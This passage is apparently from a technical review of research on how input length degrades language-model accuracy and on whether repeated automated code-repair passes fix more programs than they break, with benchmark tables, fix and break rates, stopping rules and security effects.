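In Du and colleagues' study, quality fell well before the window was nearly full. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, found losses even on short inputs. They tested GPT-4.1, which has a window of a million tokens, on inputs of 256 to 2,048 tokens, keeping a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer and adding passages from other questions.

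On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, accuracy fell from 57.5% at 256 tokens to 40.5% at 512 and 30.5% at 2,048. On SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, it fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy also fell more on HotpotQA than on SQuAD.

The HotpotQA result may overstate the effect of length. A 256-token passage can leave out the second document that a question depends on. When the model sees only that passage, it can still guess an answer from it. When the passage is mixed with 14 unrelated ones, the model may be unable to identify which one to use. Part of the drop may therefore come from missing evidence rather than length.

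Wang, Min and Zou (2026) report in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* that quality stays level up to about 40% of a 128,000-token window and then drops sharply. They measured quality by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. Mean F1 fell from 0.556 to 0.302 between 40% and 50% of the window, and it did not recover at greater lengths. They put the threshold at 43.2%, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise developers to stay below 40%.

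They tested only one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also chose not to pad or cut any text, so the questions changed along with the length. The short texts came from SQuAD and the long ones from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about whole stories. The switch between the two comes well before 40% of the window, so it can't explain the collapse, but the stories before the collapse still differed from those after it. The short texts are also described inconsistently, because the researchers place them at 5% to 10% of the window, but the texts average about 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of it. The collapse may well be real for this model, but the design can't support a figure as exact as 43.2%.

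Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, studied a task where more input ought to help. They had two open models with million-token windows translate between Javanese or Sundanese and either English or Indonesian, and gave them from 128 to about a million tokens of sample text. Quality improved at first and usually peaked between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, or 2% to 6% of the window. It then levelled off, and fell markedly somewhere in the upper half of the window. In some settings, the Qwen model ended up no better than with no examples, or worse.

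Near the limit, Qwen's average output also suddenly became much longer, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that it could no longer process the prompt normally. Truncating these outputs hardly changed the scores, so the extra text was not their only problem. In a repair loop, such a long reply could also reach the output limit and leave the file unfinished.

The four studies put the loss at very different points:

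| Model | Stated window | Where quality fell | Share of window |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-4.1 (Dhara and Sheth) | 1,000,000 | By 512 tokens, on HotpotQA | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Du and colleagues) | 128,000 | By about 7,000 tokens | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 128,000 | At about 55,000 tokens | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M (Salim and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | Sharply, from about 500,000 tokens | 50–100% |

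The tasks differ, so the rows need not agree exactly, but they also seem to mix two kinds of quality loss. One starts early and depends heavily on the task and the filler. The other is a breakdown in the upper part of the window, and so far the evidence for it comes from small open models.

The length at which quality breaks down probably depends on the model. The second model in the translation study, Nemotron 8B, was about the same size as Qwen and had the same stated window and prompts, yet its outputs lengthened less and its scores fell less steeply. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their threshold would hold for other models. One explanation they offer is rotary position embedding, a common way to mark each token's position by rotating its internal representation. They calculate that the pattern repeats after about 62,800 tokens, or 49% of the window, so the model might confuse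 distant positions. The calculation is rough, since rotary embedding uses many rates of rotation at once. Even if it is right, the threshold depends on a constant that the designers chose, and a model with a different constant would break down at a different length.

The size of the window also depends partly on configuration. To test the Qwen3 models at full length, Chroma used YaRN, a method that extends their window from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. A model that works well only up to 30,000 tokens would seem to fail at 92% of the first window but at 23% of the second. A percentage measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even within the same family.

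### Training with longer windows

A long window may also lower quality when the input is short. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested most researchers' assumption that training on longer texts can only help a model, provided there are enough good ones. They trained small models from scratch, with 20 million to 750 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained every model on the same 10 billion tokens of books, cut into pieces of a fixed length between 512 and 32,768 tokens.

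The models trained on medium-length windows did best. Scores on general language questions and multiple-choice factual questions peaked with training windows of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. For predicting ordinary text, the best window was about 8,192 tokens. This pattern held at all four model sizes. In a control with equally long pieces of text but no useful long-range context, both the early gain and the later decline disappeared, so the information in the longer pieces mattered rather than their length itself.

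The researchers' explanation is that a model can predict the next word either from what it has stored in its parameters or from what it can look up in the text before it. If the text usually supplies the answer, the model has less reason to store it. They prove a limited version of this. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model must store to keep its average error at or below ρ when it can see k tokens. Then for any longer window m,

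I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model that sees more text can always ignore the extra and do what the other one did. The proof shows that a model with a longer window can get by with storing less, but not that training will lead it to.

In a second experiment, researchers fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the question's field. The models trained with relevant documents did better when the test included documents supporting the right answer. They did worse with no documents, and even worse with documents supporting a wrong answer.

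The models trained from scratch were tiny by current standards, so the window sizes at which they peaked can't be applied to commercial systems. But some larger models fit the pattern. The researchers found that Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse on short tasks with a 128,000-token window than with a 4,000-token one, and that OLMo 3, another open model, did worse with 65,000 tokens than with 8,000. The fine-tuning result may matter more for repair loops. A model that has learned to rely on its input could also rely on the faulty parts of an earlier version of a file, though the researchers did not test that.

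### How fast needle scores have risen

Most experiments that isolate length used models from 2024 or 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. The best record of this progress is MRCR, an eight-needle test that is harder than an ordinary needle test. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes many requests and repeats one of them eight times, such as a request for a poem on one subject. The model has to return one particular response, such as the fourth poem. It can't find the right one by matching words, because all eight match equally well. The score measures how closely the model's reply matches the correct response.

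In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model scored 78.3 on inputs of about 512,000 to a million tokens. On the same test, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5. The scores quoted earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in September 2026, are also from this test. Astra scored 100% on inputs half as long.

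In between, one model did worse than its predecessor. According to allthings.how, which took its figures from the model's system card, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% on the longest inputs, less than half its predecessor's score. On inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, it scored 59.2%, compared with its predecessor's 91.9%.

| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1,000,000 | Source |
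|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | – | 24.5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |

The fall is most likely due to a difference in the amount of reasoning. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that, as he understood it, Opus 4.6 had relied on a very large reasoning budget of a kind that Opus 4.7 does not support. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a post on dev.to, reports that Anthropic attributes Opus 4.6's advantage to its mode with up to 64,000 reasoning tokens.

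Losing the fixed budget would not by itself halve the score. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 at the highest effort setting in a mode where the model decides how much to reason. It scored 76.0 on the longest inputs, 2.3 points less than with the fixed budget, and did slightly better than with the fixed budget on the shorter ones. Opus 4.7 may reason much less on this kind of task, or it may be worse at it. In either case, a developer who moved a long job from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could have lost a lot of accuracy without changing the input.

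A repair loop that keeps its history produces an input much like the test's eight near-identical items, because the old versions of the file stay in it. Few other documents look like this, so the test may seem artificial, but for repair loops a good MRCR score is more reassuring than a good score on an ordinary needle test.

The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, are harder to compare because the companies no longer report the same tests. OpenAI's table for Astra has no MRCR scores for the Claude and Gemini models it lists. The new models could also do worse than the ones they replaced, as Opus 4.7 did.

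### Reasoning over the whole input

A needle test requires a model to find one item in a long input and return it, and the model can ignore nearly everything else. Even a perfect score therefore covers only part of what a long job requires. For example, deleting an account from a ledger requires finding every entry that refers to it, and renaming a field requires updating every part of the file that depends on it.

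GraphWalks is closer to this kind of work. It fills the window with a network of nodes, each named by a random-looking string of characters, and lists which node points to which. In one version, the model must find all the "parents" of a given node, meaning every node that points to it. This is like finding every entry that refers to an account. In the other version, breadth-first search, the model must find all nodes exactly a given number of steps from a starting node. It has to find everything the first node points to, then everything those nodes point to, and so on, so a miss at one step carries over to the next. The score is again F1, but out of 100.

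Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 41.2 on breadth-first search over a set of 200 problems, half of them about 256,000 tokens long and half about a million. It scored 61.5 on the shorter half, so its score on the million-token half must have been about 21. On the parents task, it scored 95.1 on the shorter half and, by the same calculation, about 47 on the longer half. The model scored 78.3 on the eight-needle test at similar lengths.

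Later models have also improved at following links. Mowshowitz gives 58.6% for Opus 4.7 on breadth-first search between 256,000 and a million tokens, even though that model did much worse at finding needles. Agentpedia, a site that covers AI agents, has figures for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and for Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model that followed it.

| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, million-token set |
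|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Agentpedia's figures may cover only the longer problems, in which case the last column is not strictly comparable and the improvement since Opus 4.6 is larger than it looks. On the parents task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 even at the longest inputs.

Mythos 5 still scored almost 12 points lower on the longer breadth-first search problems than on the shorter ones, but length may not explain the whole drop. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input means a bigger network, which makes the search itself harder. GraphWalks therefore measures how well a model handles large problems, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Anthropic also changed the scoring and reworded some instructions, so its numbers may not match those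 from other laboratories.

By July 2026, Anthropic had moved its long-context testing further towards realistic work. The only long-context test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way, without internet access. The programs range from small text utilities to the database SQLite. A large set of hidden tests compares the new program with the original. The model works in five sessions, each with a fresh window of up to a million tokens, and starts each new session with the code from the last one. Opus 5 passed 83% of the tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. Opus 4.8 went from 80% to 90%.

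Unlike needle tests and GraphWalks, ProgramBench requires a large amount of exact output. But the model writes the code in many smaller steps, and no version of the test gives it the same task with less to read. The results show that mid-2026 models can do good work in sessions that sometimes fill the context window, but not how much better they would do in shorter sessions.

The most direct evidence on length alone in a 2026 model is the padding test described earlier, which tested only GPT-5.5 on one kind of puzzle and found no significant loss. Many repair loops require a model to write out a 30,000-token file exactly on every pass, but no comparable test measures how input length affects a current model's ability to do this. Chroma's copying test comes closest, but its models date from 2025 or earlier.

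In the earlier repair-loop example, whether length alone would lower quality depends mostly on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the first repair's 71,000-token input would exceed the length at which Wang and colleagues saw reading comprehension collapse. With GPT-6 Astra, even the fourth repair's 164,000-token input would be well below the lengths at which the model still scored 100% on the eight-needle test. If the file got worse over Astra's repairs, the errors in the history or the repairs themselves would be more likely causes than the number of tokens.

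## Whether repair passes fix more code than they break

If a file gets worse in a repair loop that is well within the context window, the repairs themselves are a likely cause. Programming is the best place to check this, because running a test suite on each version of a program shows whether it works. An experimenter can then estimate both rates in the fix-and-break model, where f is the chance that a pass fixes a failing program and b is the chance that it breaks a working one, although many studies count only the fixes.

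### Self-correction in 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write an answer, criticize it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Over seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. On school mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, because the models seldom noticed their mistakes, and ChatGPT's reviews found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. The two programming tasks were to make code faster and to make it more readable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes that the readability task scored how well the model named its variables and never checked that the rewritten programs still worked.

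Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran similar loops on questions with a definite answer. Over two rounds, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop at the first right answer, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5 to 84.3%. The models still wrote the critiques, and the answer key only kept right answers from being revised, which sets b to zero.

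Most researchers seem to have accepted the point. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and report that work on unaided self-correction has become rare. Almost every new system in the survey bases its critiques on something outside the model, such as a test run or a retrieved document.

### Loops that report test results

In July 2026, Kiecker and colleagues published the most systematic count of gains per repair pass. They ran four existing tools and a plain chat loop with three low-cost models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini), allowing up to ten repairs. The table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous pass, averaged over the models. A rise from 50 tasks to 55 counts as 10%.

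| Tool | Task | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
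| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | Writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests held back | Writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain with every tool. Each tool's curve also had much the same shape with every model. With LDB, Qwen3.5 completed only about 30% of tasks at the first attempt and Gemma-4 about 85%, yet both levelled off at about the same completion rate. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the feedback, the validator and the order of steps matter more than the model. They tested only three models, none of them a leading one, and didn't repeat every run, so the conclusion may not hold across a wider range of models.

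The last two rows of the table come from two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter that differ in when the model sees the tests. The normal version includes them in the first prompt, while the other includes them only in the report on the model's failed attempt. In that second version, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold. After the first few repairs, the two versions behaved alike, so nearly all of the gain came from giving the model information that the developer could have included in the first prompt.

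Huang and colleagues had found the same effect in Self-Refine. One of its tasks was to write text using a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt stated this requirement more clearly than the original request did. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. A developer who sees a large gain from the first repair should check whether the error report contains information missing from the request.

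In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, published in April 2026, Arimbur tested seven models with a simpler loop. Each repair prompt held the problem, the last attempt and the last error message, and the loop allowed four repairs. These are the results for five of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises:

| Model | First attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | Failures fixed |
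|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 16 of 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 17 of 28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 8 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 16 of 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 28 of 44 |

All seven models improved on both HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 257 basic problems on which the gains ranged from 16 to 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, partly because its replies mixed reasoning with code and the program that extracted the code sometimes failed to separate them. Some of its repairs may therefore have fixed only the formatting of answers that were already right.

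Repair still helped on harder problems but left most of them unsolved. Arimbur ran four of the models on 50 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from solving 0% to solving 16%, and the other three ended between 10% and 14%.

### Which errors a pass can fix

An error message helps most when it points to the fault. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist and Python reports which one. They repaired about 66% of syntax errors but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs and returns the wrong result. In that case, the error message shows that the result is wrong but not which line caused it.

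Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar order on much harder problems. They used the 32 exercises that four models had failed most often on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and allowed up to ten attempts with the whole history kept. They leniently counted a fix whenever the next version passed more test cases than the last. By that standard, the models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors in Java, about a third of wrong answers in either language and about a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. Slow programs usually need a different algorithm, and the error report gives no hint of which one.

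The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fixed 52% to 60% of their wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which answer without reasoning first, fixed 24% to 31%. So a model's ability to work out a cause from a symptom matters, even if the tool matters more in Kiecker and colleagues' comparison.

Asking for that reasoning can help too. When Arimbur prompted Llama 3.3 70B to work through what the error meant and what caused it before writing the fix, two repair attempts gained 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 when the prompt included only the error. Part of the difference could be noise, because the model's first attempts varied by three points between these runs despite identical prompts.

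In one of Zhang and Kothari's cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in ten passes for a problem called "Longest Special Path II", and all ten exceeded the time limit. The fifth program passed 99.85% of the test cases, and the other nine passed 99.56%. The fifth pass had improved the program and the sixth had undone the improvement, but the usual measure, the number of problems solved, doesn't capture either change.

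### Why the gains flatten

If a repair loop stops once a program is fixed, later passes deal mostly with the harder failures. A model would then fix fewer programs on later passes even if it were just as good at its tenth repair as at its first, so a flattening curve doesn't prove that repetition makes a model worse at repair.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, presents evidence that this explains much of the flattening. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks in Python and Java. They generated five first drafts for each task and put failing drafts through up to ten repairs. A failing draft was 36 times more likely to be fixed if at least one other draft for the same task had already passed. The task mattered more than how close the draft was to working. The first repair produced 53%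 of the total improvement.

But some loops do get stuck. When the prompt contained only a critique, about 38% of the drafts that never recovered came back as the same wrong program for ten attempts. When it also contained the full history of earlier repairs, about 49% did. Keeping the history didn't raise the overall recovery rate, and on APPS-Comp, the hardest of the four benchmarks, it lowered results by 7.5 points. This fits the anchoring that Verma described, in which a model that can see its failed program tends to write it again. It also shows that history can do some harm in models as recent as late 2025, although the design can't separate the effect of the old attempts from that of the longer prompt.

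When repairs stop helping also depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. In Zhang and Kothari's study, the two models without reasoning often stopped improving after one or two repairs, while the reasoning models kept solving more problems. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in a single attempt, but it solved 68.8% within ten attempts in a run that the researchers used to choose settings. They had picked the problems because the models failed them, so a second try would probably have done somewhat better even without feedback. Still, a limit of three repairs would have prevented some of these successes.

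### Self-critique against test results

In the studies by Kiecker and colleagues, Arimbur, and Zhang and Kothari, the loop ends when a program passes. A working program never goes back to the model, so the curves cannot fall and cannot be used to estimate b.

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation*, an August 2026 preprint, counts both fixes and breaks. Seven models wrote programs for three Python benchmarks, then repaired each draft once with Self-Refine and, separately, once with Self-Debug. Self-Refine gives the model its own critique, while Self-Debug gives it test results and its own explanation of the code. Because both methods started from the same drafts, luck in the first attempt can't explain the difference between their results.

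| Method | Combinations of model and benchmark that improved | Unchanged | Got worse | Largest change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-Debug (test results) | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 points |
| Self-Refine (self-critique) | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 points |

Self-Debug rarely damaged a working program. Self-Refine often broke more code than it fixed and used more tokens. The preprint adds that test results helped only when the model acted on a reported failure and its revision worked.

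*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (ICLR 2026) describes how repair passes can break working code. On LiveCodeBench, Self-Refine did not reliably raise scores and often lowered them. The critic reported flaws in programs that had none, and the model then changed working code to fix them. The researchers also tried smaller models as critics to save money, but the results became less stable and total costs rose because the loops ran longer.

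The prompt may contribute to this, because asking a model to list what is wrong with a program implies that the program has errors. When Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording, such as asking GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell less on some tests. None of their prompts improved accuracy on school mathematics or common-sense questions.

### Revising a program that already works

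In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when a repair loop with real test results continues after the code works. They took 30 faulty programs for HumanEval tasks and had Qwen2.5-7B revise each one three times, whether or not it worked in between. They did this five times with each of six kinds of feedback, for a total of 900 runs. They counted a program as correct only if it passed the tests shown to the model and two further sets that the model didn't see.

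The most detailed feedback was a trace, which gave the result, the number of tests passed and up to three failures in full. The table shows the share of programs that were correct after each revision.

| Feedback | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trace of the current program | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Pass or fail only | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| None | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
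| Trace of the previous version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| *Ever correct, with current trace* | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

With current traces, the first revision did better than with any other feedback in the table, but the second made the results much worse. Even so, the share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point kept rising.

The second revision broke more programs than it fixed, even though the number of runs that had ever succeeded rose. Of the 150 runs with current traces, 123 had working programs after the first revision and 27 didn't. After the second, 127 runs had succeeded at some point, so the revision fixed four of the 27. But only 101 programs now worked, so it must also have broken 26 of the 123. In the fix-and-break model, the share of failing programs fixed is f = 4/27, or 0.15, and the share of working programs broken is b = 26/123, or 0.21. Because only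 27 programs were failing, that fix rate repaired just four, so the revision could have broken at most four working programs, about 3%, without a net loss.

The share of runs that have ever produced a correct program can't fall, because a run still counts if a later revision breaks the program. This is the right measure for a loop that stops at the first working version or saves it, because the user gets that version. It overstates the success of a loop that returns the last version. By the third revision, 24 of the 150 runs had produced a correct program and then broken it.

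The drop doesn't show that a second revision is always harmful, because correctness hardly changed with pass-or-fail feedback or with none at all. Gao and colleagues reject both "more rounds help" and "more rounds hurt" as general rules. Some breaks in their work were also accidental. In a later experiment, the same model broke a program five times with current traces, each time by replying that it was done without including any code. The software treated the missing code as a new, faulty version. A loop that accepted "no change" as a valid reply would have kept the working program.

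### When to stop

Gao and colleagues replayed the 900 runs with different stopping rules. One rule accepted a program when the model declared it finished. This rule accepted almost every run, and 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. A stricter rule also required the program to pass the visible tests, and only 2.4% of the programs it accepted were wrong. The stricter rule rejected about a fifth of the runs, but it raised the share of all runs that ended with an accepted, correct program from 70.3% to 77.8%.

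A model can sometimes stand in for the tests. The larger Qwen2.5-14B, judging each program in a fresh context, accepted 79.4% of runs, and 4.6% of those were wrong. That is close to the result with visible tests and far better than relying on the writing model's own declaration. An unrelated model helps little as a judge if it can't tell good code from bad. When the cut-off was set so that each judge accepted 70% of programs, 24% of the programs accepted by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model from a different company, were wrong, compared with about 4% for Qwen2.5-14B.

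The researchers then tested a guarded loop in new runs. It accepted a revision only if the program passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise went back to the last good version. The ordinary loop left 13 of 135 initially correct programs broken, while the guarded loop left none broken. This difference was not statistically significant, since all 13 came from three tasks. The guarded loop fixed fewer of the programs that started wrong, 93 of 135 against 100, probably because it discarded partial repairs that a later pass could have completed.

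*HERO* (2026), a system for refining generated programs, takes a similarly cautious approach. It keeps the first version by default, rather than asking for improvements, and changes it only when the results of running it, or comparison with verified examples, clearly support a change. A changed version must run successfully before the system will submit it.

### Out-of-date error reports

A correct error report can do harm if it describes an earlier version of the program. Gao and colleagues isolated this effect by starting every test from the same frozen programs, one correct and one faulty for each of 27 tasks. They gave a model the correct version with one of five kinds of feedback, told it that it could return the code unchanged, and repeated each test five times. The table shows how many of the 135 correct programs the model broke.

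| Feedback given with a correct program | Broken by Qwen2.5-7B | Broken by Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass or fail for this program | 0 | 4 |
| Trace of this program | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a trace | 2 | 17 |
| Trace of the faulty version | 12 | 34 |

In one task, the correct program shifts letters four places along the alphabet, but the faulty version shifted them 12. When Qwen2.5-7B received the corrected program with the old report on the faulty version, it changed the four back to 12 in all five repetitions. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, and its only flaw was that it described the earlier program.

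The outdated trace hurt the larger model more. That model broke 25% of correct programs with the outdated trace and 3% with the current one, a statistically significant difference. But it also broke 17 programs when given neutral text of the same length, unrelated to the task. The difference between outdated traces and neutral text is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of the harm may therefore come from having any extra text in the prompt, and some from its content.

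The larger model fixed 126 of 135 faulty programs with no feedback and 120 with the current trace. These exercises are so short that the model could find most faults by reading the code. Accurate feedback seems to have helped it mainly by keeping it from changing correct programs.

A loop that keeps its history has outdated reports in its input from the second repair onwards. The danger is probably smaller there than in the experiment, which presented the old trace as if it described the current code. In an ordinary conversation, the order of messages shows which report belongs to which version. To prevent the mismatch, Gao and colleagues suggest storing each report with a hash of the code it came from, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. If the stored hash doesn't match the current code's, the software reruns the tests before asking for a repair.

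### Repair without tests or a specification

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, September 2026) tested repeated repair under the harshest conditions. Two small models were given a C++ program and asked to fix any bugs, and the result was fed back in for up to 100 rounds. The programs were about 40 lines long and came from 20 competition problems, with 40 submissions for each. The models got no test results and no record of earlier rounds. They also weren't given the problem statement, so they had to guess what the program was supposed to do.

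In one version, the model wrote the whole corrected program each time. In the other, it named the most important bug and replaced only the lines involved. The table gives the rates per pass with randomness switched off.

| Model and method | f, programs that began correct | b, programs that began correct | f, programs that began wrong | b, programs that began wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, small edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
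| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, small edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Programs can switch between correct and incorrect during the repair passes, so every row has both a fix rate and a break rate. Only Gemini, when rewriting whole files that began wrong, fixed programs at a higher rate than it broke them. If the rates in the first row held steady, the share of correct programs would fall from 100% and settle at 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%.

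Small edits did more damage than whole rewrites, which is surprising because they leave most of the program untouched. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole program lets the model keep the logic consistent, whereas a single edit may require a compensating change elsewhere. They also suspect that a model tends to solve a problem in one way and misidentifies other approaches as bugs. The advantage of whole rewrites may not extend to long files, where the model must reproduce thousands of lines and could introduce an error in any of them.

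Small edits also led to more cycles, in which the loop made and undid the same changes indefinitely. In one example, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, although its explanation supported `l - k + 1`. In the next round, it restored `l - k + 1` while explaining what was wrong with it. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a faulty one. The software running the loop could easily detect such reversals by comparing each version with the earlier ones.

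The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations on programs it confidently classified as faulty with those on programs it classified as sound, and took the average difference as a direction. When they pushed the activations away from "faulty", the model stopped making edits, so it preserved every correct program and fixed none of the faulty ones. Suppressing edits in this model reduced both b and f to zero, so the remedy would be to identify more accurately which programs need repair.

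Tests don't catch every bug that unnecessary changes introduce, either. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of repairing regressions, describes a program that needed one more check before reading two bytes of a message. The model added six checks. One made the program skip a time field in certain incomplete messages, so it later read part of the time as status information and recorded a false position. The test suite had no such message, so the repair passed. A break rate measured with tests is therefore a minimum.

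### Short programs and older models

Most of these experiments used programs of a few dozen lines at most. HumanEval tasks each require a single function, and many are simple for a competent model. A repair pass over a long program has more places to introduce a fault, and often more code depends on whatever it changes.

Gao and colleagues did test real software, using 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects, but their models rarely fixed the bugs. In 288 runs with Qwen2.5-14B, half of them guarded, the loop accepted only five repairs, all from unguarded runs, and only one was correct. Three newer or larger open models did little better. The experiment can't show whether guarded loops work on whole projects, because the models produced almost nothing for the guard to protect.

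Most of the models are old or small. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the strongest in the studies that name their models. Newer models probably have a higher f. It is harder to say whether their b has fallen enough to match their better first attempts.

There is little evidence on the models of 2026 beyond an informal test. Latitude's *Benchmarking frontier models as coding agents*, an undated post by a company that sells monitoring tools, reports 410 runs with two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol) and three from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8). Each model got small JavaScript projects with a bug report, first with the test suite and then without it. All five fixed the bugs with little trouble and differed mainly in cost, speed and willingness to do the work. The tasks were too easy to rank the models by repair ability, and because every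 project came with a bug report, the test doesn't show what a model would do to code that has no bug.

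## Whether repeated passes make code less secure or harder to maintain

A repair loop tends to improve whatever its validator checks, while other qualities can get worse unnoticed. For example, a login function can pass all its tests and still store passwords as plain text. For the October 2026 review *Beyond Passing Tests*, leading models attempted SusVibes, a set of programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. Each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. A loop that ran only the functional tests would accept that insecure code on the first attempt.

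### Asking a model to improve secure code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested whether further passes add vulnerabilities. They started with ten C and Java programs for security-sensitive tasks, such as hashing passwords and building database queries. Several analysis tools and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four prompt styles, producing 400 versions. After each round, the researchers examined the new version by hand and with static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it.

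| What the prompts asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical | Most common kind |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Faster or leaner code | 124 | 37 | Memory safety |
| New features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency |
| "Better" code, with no detail | 67 | 14 | Input validation |
| More secure code | 38 | 7 | Cryptography |

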